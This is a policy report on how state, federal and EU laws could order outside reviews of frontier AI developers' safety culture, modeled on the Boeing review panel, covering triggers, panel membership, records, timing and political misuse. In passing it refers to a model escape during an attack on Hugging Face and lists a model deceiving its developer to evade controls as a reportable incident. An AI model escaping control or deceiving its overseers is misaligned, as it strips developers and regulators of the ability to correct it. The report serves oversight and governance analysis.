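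Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether SB 53 is being enforced. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

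One part of SB 53 concerns culture. Large developers must give employees who handle catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns, update those employees monthly on what happens to their reports, and inform directors about the reports every quarter. But the law does not require anyone to check whether employees trust the reporting system.

### New York's new office and Illinois's audits

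New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after the legislature amended it to match California's law more closely. The two laws now require identical safety frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act differs mainly in its regulator. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and enforce parts of the law, while the attorney general will enforce others. The department will have broad authority to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might be able to require developers to submit evidence that employees understand and follow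 the safety framework. No one has tested whether the act would support a rule ordering interviews by outsiders, and a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

Illinois went further than either state in July 2026, when it became the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini reports that the auditor will be entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, but that the company can impose security and confidentiality rules.

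The auditor has to judge whether the developer substantially complied with its framework. If a framework promises that a safety committee will review every new model before release, the auditor can check that the committee met and approved each one. The company might still pass if committee members privately thought they could not refuse, because it had done what it promised. A framework that also promised to protect dissent would give the auditor a reason to look into whether members felt able to refuse, but the company writes its own framework. How far an Illinois audit can examine a company's culture will not be tested until at least 2028.

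### The European Commission's power to test models

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power to test models than any of the three state laws gives a regulator. The Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk (one that could cause serious harm across the EU), it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts can use the model through a programming interface or ask for its source code. A scientific panel can warn the Commission about a model, but the Commission decides whether to evaluate it.

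These experts have a narrower job than the Boeing panel had. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not give them a right to enter offices or interview employees, and do not require the Commission to publish the evaluation. If the experts find a serious systemic risk, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

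The Commission's best route to evidence about culture is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to promoting a healthy attitude to risk among their staff. One example the code gives is anonymous surveys showing that employees are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. The Commission could plausibly demand those survey results from a signatory as evidence of compliance. Whether poor results would breach the Act is untested, and a company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

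### The Federal Trade Commission

The US has no regulator for frontier AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer written questions about their organization, conduct, practices and management, even if it does not suspect a violation. In 2025 the FTC used this power to question OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots that act as companions for children.

The FTC could ask a developer how it handles safety warnings or what its staff surveys found. But the company would write the answers, and no one would interview employees to check them. The FTC has also required outside assessments of privacy and data security programs in settlements with companies. To get an assessment of safety culture this way, it would first need a case against a developer, such as one alleging that the developer had misled customers about its safety practices. The FTC does not appear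 to have tried either approach.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would create two kinds of outside review. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private reviewer licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the company's "governance policies and practices" were adequate. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI.

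The bill would make any loss of control over a frontier model reportable, even if nobody was hurt. If it had been in force during the attack on Hugging Face, and assuming OpenAI qualified as very large, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the escape after learning enough to believe it had occurred. A new under secretary of commerce could then have ordered an extra assessment. The reviewer could have demanded unredacted records and access to personnel, including the people who saw the warnings on 27 June and 5 July. If OpenAI had refused, it could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million a day, whereas section 103 set no penalty.

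In a regular assessment, the reviewer would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended corrections. The reviewer would then have another seven days to say whether the explanation was adequate, a role the Boeing panel did not have.

The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of each regular report within 30 days. However, the publication requirement refers to the subsection on regular assessments, and the power to order an extra one is in a different subsection. It is therefore unclear whether the developer would have to publish a review ordered after an accident.

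Section 5 of the bill, which governs these reviews, does not mention safety culture. A reviewer could reasonably treat fear of retaliation as part of a company's governance practices. But the bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, so the reviewer would have to explain how that fear increased those risks. The developer could argue that employee surveys and promotion decisions were irrelevant.

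The developer would also choose and pay its reviewer. A reviewer that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient, although the under secretary could revoke its license for losing its independence or approving unsafe models. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how independent the reviewers are.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The new text would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident such as an escaped model, but it would provide no equivalent channel for an employee who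 knew only that managers were ignoring the framework.

The table compares the main laws and the bill. It leaves out the bill's annual compliance audit and Illinois's version of it.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start an inquiry? | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services or attorney general | European Commission | Under secretary of commerce; regular reviews need no order |
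| What event starts it? | A suspected violation | A suspected violation | Doubts about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | A six-month cycle, or an official's order, for example after an incident |
| Can outsiders enter, read records and interview staff? | No | No express right | Experts can test the model and see source code, but have no right to enter or interview | Access to records, staff and systems; no express right of entry |
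| Must the result be published? | No | No | No | Yes, with redactions; unclear for reviews ordered after an incident |
| What can the authority do next? | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fine the developer, or restrict or recall the model | Seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, or suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

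A model could be suspended under the FRONTIER Act only if the secretary of commerce found that the model itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk, so a bad report on the developer's safety culture would not be enough. Section 103 set no such condition for restricting Boeing's delegated powers.

### Federal preemption

If passed, the FRONTIER Act would also limit what states could do. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill is meant to displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, so Bonta could probably continue a consumer protection case. But a state could not easily order its own review if it thought the federal reviews did not adequately cover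 safety culture.

The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, had been pushing for the committee to take it up that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. It would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests. The reported terms cover what a company builds but not how it treats employees who object.

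In late November, Congress was still considering whether to set a single national set of rules or a minimum standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The state laws therefore still apply.

### What committees can already obtain

A congressional committee can investigate a developer without a new law. The Supreme Court has recognized since 1927 that Congress can compel evidence on subjects about which it could legislate, and AI safety is clearly one of them. A committee could subpoena the minutes of OpenAI's safety meetings, its employee surveys and the messages about the two warnings. It could also question executives and engineers under oath, which the Boeing panel could not do.

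A subpoena does not entitle a committee to walk through a company's offices or interview hundreds of employees informally, and a committee cannot order a company to change its practices. If the company refuses, Congress has to pursue contempt proceedings or go to court, which can take months or years. A House subpoena also expires with the Congress that issued it, so one sent in December 2026 would have to be reissued in January.

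Committees have used this power on OpenAI, though not over safety. Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported that Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2025. Jordan sought information about the company's dealings with foreign governments on rules that he thought could restrict Americans' speech.

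After the attack on Hugging Face, members of Congress mostly wrote letters. The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for a formal investigation. By about 10 August, The Next Web had counted five letters from House and Senate members to or about the companies, but no hearings or subpoenas.

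Rep. Greg Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI for its logs. The company answered some questions but did not release the logs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Casar could not issue a subpoena himself because he was in the minority party, but the law would have allowed the majority to demand the logs.

### What a single statute could add

Congress could order a review of AI developers with a statute of a few pages, as it did for Boeing, without adopting the FRONTIER Act's whole licensing system. The statute could define the covered companies by revenue and AI spending so that only a handful qualified. It would name an agency to convene the panel, set out who sits on it and what it can read, and require a public report. Describing a class of companies, as section 103 did, would also help defend the law against a claim that it singled out one company for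 punishment, which the Constitution forbids.

The government would find it harder to send reviewers into an AI developer's facilities than into Boeing's. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Industries with a history of close regulation are an exception, but frontier AI has little such history, so a statute would probably have to let a developer contest an inspection before a judge. Demands for documents raise fewer difficulties because the company can challenge them before handing anything over.

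The statute would also need penalties for refusing access, to give the developer a reason to cooperate. Boeing risked losing its authority to certify aircraft, but AI developers hold no comparable federal permission that an agency could withdraw. If Congress wanted the findings to have consequences, it would have to specify what the agency could do in response to a critical report.

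## How a law could trigger and run a review of an AI developer

Nobody appears to have proposed a law that would order an expert review of an AI developer like the one section 103 ordered for Boeing. Researchers, lawmakers and companies have proposed parts of such a law, and some have drawn on the Boeing case. Apart from those published proposals, the comparison of triggers, the panel design and the timing estimates are this report's own analysis.

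### Who has proposed outside reviews

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues make the most direct use of the Boeing case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026). Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization gradually accepts a practice that breaks its own safety norms because nothing has gone wrong yet. They find it in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that the same pressures now act on AI developers.

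The paper compares AI developers to Boeing because the companies define, conduct and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to restrain them. It proposes an outside evaluator, modeled on the NTSB, that doesn't need the developer's cooperation or money and can publish its findings. This evaluator would mainly assess models. For the workplace, the paper recommends that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. The paper's three cases all ended in disaster, so they show how such drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster, as the authors acknowledge.

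*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to proposing a review of culture. It suggests that auditors could assess whether a developer has a strong safety culture. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which visits nuclear facilities to review documents and procedures and learn what employees think about safety.

Politicians and companies have paid more attention to the models themselves. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate hearing on the Boeing panel, published six principles for regulating frontier AI in October 2026. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cantwell does not appear to have suggested a Boeing-style panel for AI developers. She did write a bill that would create one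 for the FAA, and it has since passed in committee, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Legislation to Strengthen FAA’s Safety Management System* (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a testing regime for AI modeled on the FAA's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The companies have also made two voluntary plans. In September, six of them agreed with the White House to accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review their internal controls. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a self-regulatory body like the one for American brokerage firms. It would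 set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce the standards, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Either plan could produce useful evidence about culture, but a company could withdraw if the evidence became embarrassing.

### Four ways to start a review

Congress could order a single review by statute, as it did for Boeing. It could choose questions that fit the problem, and no official could start a review alone. But Congress passed section 103 more than 21 months after the second MAX crash, and it may be slower with AI. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called consensus on it "elusive," Duball reports.

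A standing law could instead start a review after a serious incident, and how early the review could begin would depend on how the law defined such an incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on outside reviewers, three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. They are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, and loss of control over a model. With that definition, a review could begin before anyone died, whereas the Boeing review followed 346 deaths.

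The main drawback is that a company might report fewer incidents if each report triggered a panel review. Congress could reduce this problem by making the penalty for hiding an incident much worse than undergoing a review. It should also have a separate body reconstruct the incident, as the NTSB did after the Boeing door plug blew out. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, so a panel that began work after an AI accident could spend all its time on how the accident happened and never examine the company's safety culture.

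Complaints from employees could reveal a problem earlier. But the number of complaints is a poor automatic trigger because a low number may only mean that employees are afraid, as with Speak Up reports at Boeing. Requiring proof of retaliation would make the trigger too slow. The allegations of pressure at Boeing that the FAA had resolved took almost a year on average to close. A workable rule would let an official start a short preliminary inquiry after several credible complaints, and convene the panel if documents supported the complaints.

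The last option is to hold reviews on a fixed schedule. The FRONTIER Act's reviews, which the newsletter Policy Gradients describes, would take place every six months. A schedule doesn't depend on an accident, a brave employee or an official's opinion of the company. Barkett and colleagues' argument about past success also supports a schedule, because a long period without an accident can make a company careless, and no incident would trigger a review during that period. However, some reviews would find little, and employees might come to treat the interviews as routine.

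### How the nuclear regulator escalates

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has combined several of these triggers in a standing system. For most of the past two decades, its inspectors have graded their findings by risk as green, white, yellow or red, and the plants have reported measures such as unplanned shutdowns that the commission grades the same way. The combined results place each plant in one of five categories:

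| Results at the plant | What the NRC does |
|---|---|
| All green | Carries out normal inspections |
| One or two white results | Inspects the cause of the problem |
| One yellow, or several white in the same area of safety | Checks whether the safety culture contributed, and can ask the company for an independent assessment of it |
| One red, or repeated or multiple serious weaknesses | Expects an assessment of safety culture by outsiders, and sends its own team to check it |
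| Unacceptable performance | Does not let the plant operate |

The NRC added safety culture to this system in 2006, after a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and left only a thin inner lining. The company had missed or explained away the signs for years while it kept the plant running.

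Arkansas Nuclear One, a plant with two reactors, shows how the system works. In March 2013 a temporary crane collapsed while lifting a generator part weighing about 500 tons, killing a worker and cutting off some of the plant's power. The NRC issued yellow findings over the accident and later over flood protection. In March 2015 it moved both reactors into the second-worst category. Outsiders then assessed the plant's safety culture, and an NRC team inspected the plant in early 2016. The plant returned to normal oversight in 2018.

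The NRC can also act on complaints alone, without waiting for a fault in a reactor. In 2016 it wrote to the operator of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that control room staff did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and demanded a plan to correct this.

For AI, the most useful feature of the NRC's system is that stronger evidence leads to a larger response. A law could therefore allow steps between ignoring a complaint and sending in a panel. But the NRC has inspectors stationed at every plant, decades of comparable data and the power to suspend a plant's license. It also took two years after the Arkansas accident to require an outside assessment.

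An AI version could begin with an annual anonymous survey, which the government would write and an outside firm would conduct at every covered developer. A warning sign, such as poor survey results or a credible complaint of retaliation, would trigger a preliminary inquiry. A serious incident, or an inquiry that confirmed the warning, would trigger a full panel. Every developer would also have a full review every two years, whatever its record.

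### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

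Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, one of the two research groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with the group. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

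OpenAI reportedly acted after it checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, the other group in the investigation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that the three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to keep such details secret, particularly after a summer of security failures.

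Outside opinion is also divided. Twenty House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI took no firm position on the firings. He pointed out that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press, and he thought disclosures to private groups probably shouldn't be protected.

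A review panel could read OpenAI's policy on outside evaluators and check how managers had applied it to other people, without having to decide whether the company had the right to fire the researchers. The evidence would support the researchers if employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons had kept their jobs, and the company if the rule was clear and OpenAI enforced it evenly. Either way, the panel could survey the remaining safety staff on whether they had become more reluctant to speak to evaluators or to their own managers.

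An incident trigger would have worked best here. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so a panel could already have been interviewing staff when the company fired the three employees. A complaint trigger might also have worked. A single dispute involving three people is not clearly a pattern, but there was other evidence. According to the Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

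### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitments to pause AI development unilaterally if its safeguards proved inadequate. It argued that if a careful company stopped while its competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious because a pause by one company might only change which company builds a dangerous model first.

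Critics saw the change as a sign that competition had overcome the company's principles. In *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), The Next Web reported that a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they probably didn't agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

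A developer can make a decision like this one without breaking a rule or hiding a hazard. A panel could ask whether safety staff objected, whether the directors heard their objections, and whether a product deadline influenced the timing. It shouldn't judge whether unilateral pauses are a good policy, because that is a political and strategic question. The Boeing panel treated a milder change in a similar way when it recorded that the company's policy no longer called safety its "top priority" but did not ask Boeing to restore the old wording.

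| Trigger | OpenAI's dismissals | Anthropic's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single statute | Only if Congress passed one | Only if Congress passed one |
| Serious incident | Yes, because of the earlier attack on Hugging Face | No |
| Pattern of complaints | Possibly, after a preliminary inquiry | Not unless employees complained |
| Fixed schedule | Yes, at the next review | Yes, at the next review |

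Only the schedule would reliably cover both cases. A law could also require a preliminary inquiry when a company weakens a published safety commitment, but that could discourage companies from making commitments at all. The inquiry should therefore be brief and end without a panel if the company can show that it weighed the objections. The same rule could apply when a company closes a safety team. In August, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, the third safety group it had dismantled, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Such a reorganization may be harmless or even useful, and an inquiry could establish who had taken over the work.

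### What the panel would judge

Section 103 used an international aviation manual as its standard. AI has no such manual, so a developer could object that "safety culture" would mean whatever the panel wanted.

Some research supports the objection. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. Scoring culture from documents can also easily mislead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75 percent for a strong risk culture because its published framework mentioned building "risk-aware practices" into employees' daily work, and Boeing's manuals would also have scored well by that method in 2023.

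The best reply is that a panel can answer specific questions about conduct without giving culture a score. Congress could adapt section 103's three questions as follows:

- When an employee or an automated monitor reports a hazard, does someone with the authority to stop the work respond in time?
- Do deadlines or competition weaken decisions about testing, security and release?
- Can the people who judge a model's risks reach an unwelcome conclusion without damaging their careers?

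In a review of OpenAI, members would first ask who received each of the two security warnings during its hacking tests and whether those people could have stopped the tests. They could agree on the answers even if they disagreed about how to define safety culture.

Congress could also have a standards agency adapt the nine traits of a positive safety culture that the NRC adopted in 2011, which include a questioning attitude and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. This would let companies know in advance what the panel would look for. It would also avoid a weakness of the Boeing review, in which the panel judged Boeing partly against Boeing's own policies.

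### Who would sit on it

Eight members of the Boeing panel came from airlines and other companies with delegated powers. An AI panel could not easily copy this, because most people who understand frontier models work for the company under review or one of its few direct competitors. Airbus withdrew its employee from the Boeing panel because it competes with Boeing. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier systems comes from building them, so the gap in expertise between the companies and outsiders grows every year.

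Unions chose six members of the Boeing panel, including two who represented Boeing workers. Few employees of AI developers belong to a union, so an AI law would need another way to give them a voice. A panel of 13 could look like this:

| Members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Safety culture specialists from nuclear power, aviation or medicine | 3 |
| AI researchers from universities or nonprofit groups | 3 |
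| Computer security specialists | 2 |
| Government employees who evaluate AI models | 2 |
| Former employees of frontier developers | 2 |
| Lawyer who handles whistleblower cases | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

Adopting a finding would require six votes and adopting a recommendation would require nine, close to the proportions in section 103. No single group in the table could block a recommendation. Employees of the company under review would elect two colleagues by secret ballot to advise the panel without voting. Competitors could describe normal industry practice in writing but would not see the company's files.

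Section 103 required members to disclose their financial interests but not to sell anything. Disclosure alone would be too weak for a review of an AI developer, because former employees who serve as members may hold shares worth more than they could earn in the rest of their careers. A member should have to sell any stake in a frontier developer or give up the seat. This rule would exclude some of the best-informed candidates, particularly those whose shares are hard to sell, but without it a favorable report could raise the value of members' own shares.

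The government should also pay the members to work full time. The Boeing panel's part-time schedule would be too slow for a company that may release several models during a review.

### Secret records and coached interviews

A panel studying a developer's safety culture would need internal messages about hazards, minutes of safety meetings, alerts from monitoring systems, staff surveys, and records of pay and promotion. It would rarely need the developer's most valuable secrets, which are its model weights and training methods. Members could read the most sensitive files on company computers in the developer's offices and take away only notes that a security officer had checked. Only members with security clearances would see records of classified government work.

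The law should let the panel search these records itself. The Boeing panel relied on requests, which can miss a lot. For example, OpenAI's 31 August reply to Rep. Greg Casar did not mention the two employees' warnings, according to the House Democrats' later letter. The law should also require the developer to preserve its records, including work messages on personal phones, from the day a trigger occurs.

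Some Boeing employees said that company lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. An AI developer would probably do the same, and its employees may have more to lose because many own company shares. A law can't stop lawyers from giving advice, but it can make coaching less effective:

- The panel would choose interviewees at random from a full staff list, and add people with relevant knowledge.
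- It would conduct an anonymous survey before the first interview.
- It would offer every interviewee a lawyer whom the company had not chosen.
- It would interview former employees, whose confidentiality agreements would not apply.

Old messages would be the best check, because people wrote them before anyone expected a review. The New York Times learned from company emails how the OpenAI executives responded to the warnings. A panel with those emails could ask an executive about a particular decision instead of asking whether safety came first.

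The panel should also legally be a government body. According to Bullock, California employees are protected when they report to the government but not when they report to a private group. The reviewers in the FRONTIER Act would be private organizations, so an employee who volunteered information to one might not have the same protection unless Congress added it. OpenAI's dismissals show why that protection matters. The company had brought in METR itself but still fired its technical contact after a dispute about how he communicated with the group.

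### Publication and follow-up

The FAA had to publish the Boeing panel's report within five days, and an AI law could keep that rule. Before the report was final, the company would have two weeks to identify trade secrets and security risks in it. A career official would settle disputes about them, as under section 103, but would come from an agency the report did not criticize.

The report should include the figures that the Boeing panel left out, such as how many people it interviewed, how many reported pressure and how many answered each survey. If 40 of 200 safety researchers said they feared retaliation, readers could judge how serious the problem was, and a later survey could show whether it had improved. At a small company, figures for a single team might identify someone, so the panel could combine the results from teams of fewer than ten people.

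The U.S. Congress ended the Boeing panel on the day it submitted its report. In a review of an AI developer, three panel members could stay on for two years with access to new records. Every 90 days they would publish a list of the recommendations and state which ones the company had completed. They would also repeat the survey after a year. This would cost little and would show the public how many recommendations had been completed, a count it does not have for Boeing.

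### A sanction without a delegated power

The FAA could take back the work it had delegated to Boeing, but the government has delegated nothing to OpenAI or Anthropic, so critics could reasonably conclude that a panel's report would be interesting but lead to no change.

One reply is that AI developers already make the decisions that Boeing needed permission to make. They decide whether their own models are safe to train, use and release, because the government has never claimed that power. Congress could claim part of it, for example by adopting a testing regime like the one Anthropic proposed. The government could then require extra tests from a developer that received a critical report, just as the FAA took back the job of issuing certificates for individual aircraft.

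Congress could also provide sanctions without creating a full licensing system. A company that refused access to its records or staff would pay a daily fine. After a critical finding, the agency could order the company to correct the weakness by a certain date, and restrict the affected activity if the company missed it. At OpenAI, the agency might bar hacking tests on the most capable models until someone outside the test team could stop the tests.

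Such a restriction is less drastic than it sounds because, according to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had itself paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight existed. A review could provide the conditions for ending such a pause.

The agency should not be able to stop a company's work because of a poor survey result alone. It should have to connect the weakness found in the survey to a specific danger, and the company should be able to appeal to a court. The FAA's limit on 737 production worked partly because the agency had evidence from the factory as well as the panel's report.

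### How quickly the panel would have to work

The Boeing review took 38 months from the passage of the law to the report. AI changes much more in that time than aircraft manufacturing does. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. If that pace continued, the delays at Boeing would translate as follows:

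| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage of section 103 to the report | 38 | 10.6 | About 1,500 times |
| First meeting to the report | 11.9 | 3.3 | About 10 times |
| Section 103's deadlines (30 days plus 270) | 9.9 | 2.7 | Almost 7 times |
| A faster AI review (10 days plus 120) | 4.3 | 1.2 | About 2.3 times |

The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Even if an AI panel met section 103's deadlines, that figure could reach about 180 hours, or more than a month of full-time work, by the time the panel reported. The panel might recommend better supervision of agents that work for a day when the company was already using agents that worked for weeks. These figures are only a rough guide because METR's trend comes largely from software tasks and may not continue.

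A company's culture changes more slowly than its software. Michael Whitaker expected Boeing's culture to take three to five years to change. A finding that managers ignored warnings could still be correct after a year, by which time a finding about a particular safeguard might be useless. The panel should therefore concentrate on how the company makes decisions and leave the technical details to model evaluators.

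A total deadline of 130 days is demanding but possible. The Boeing panel held its 250 interviews in 11 weeks with part-time members. A full-time panel that also took 11 weeks for interviews would have about six weeks left to read records and write the report. For the panel to start within ten days, the government would have to appoint members and complete their security checks before any trigger occurred. The panel could also use AI to search the company's messages, though not the company's own models.

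If members discovered a serious hazard during the review, the law should require them to tell the agency and the company immediately, without waiting for the 130 days to end. The two years between scheduled reviews would span more than six doublings, so the annual survey and the other triggers would be necessary.

### Political misuse

A government could use a review to punish a company it disliked. A review of culture is unusually easy to misuse this way, because investigators who read enough internal messages will almost always find something embarrassing.

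The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that the concern is realistic. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models threatened security. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that this ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

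Whether or not the designation was justified, an administration in such a dispute might want the power to read the company's internal messages and interview its staff. It could describe a refusal to accept certain military uses as a defect in the company's culture.

The law could make this harder. It could limit the panel to the three questions and exclude a company's political views, public statements and choice of customers. Congressional leaders of both parties could appoint the members for fixed terms, so that a president could not replace them during a review. The law could also let a company ask a court to stop a review that had no valid trigger.

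Courts would offer only partial protection, since judges disagreed about the two designations. The fixed schedule would help more, because every large developer would face the same survey and review whether or not it was on good terms with the government. It would also prevent officials from protecting a favored company by never ordering a review.
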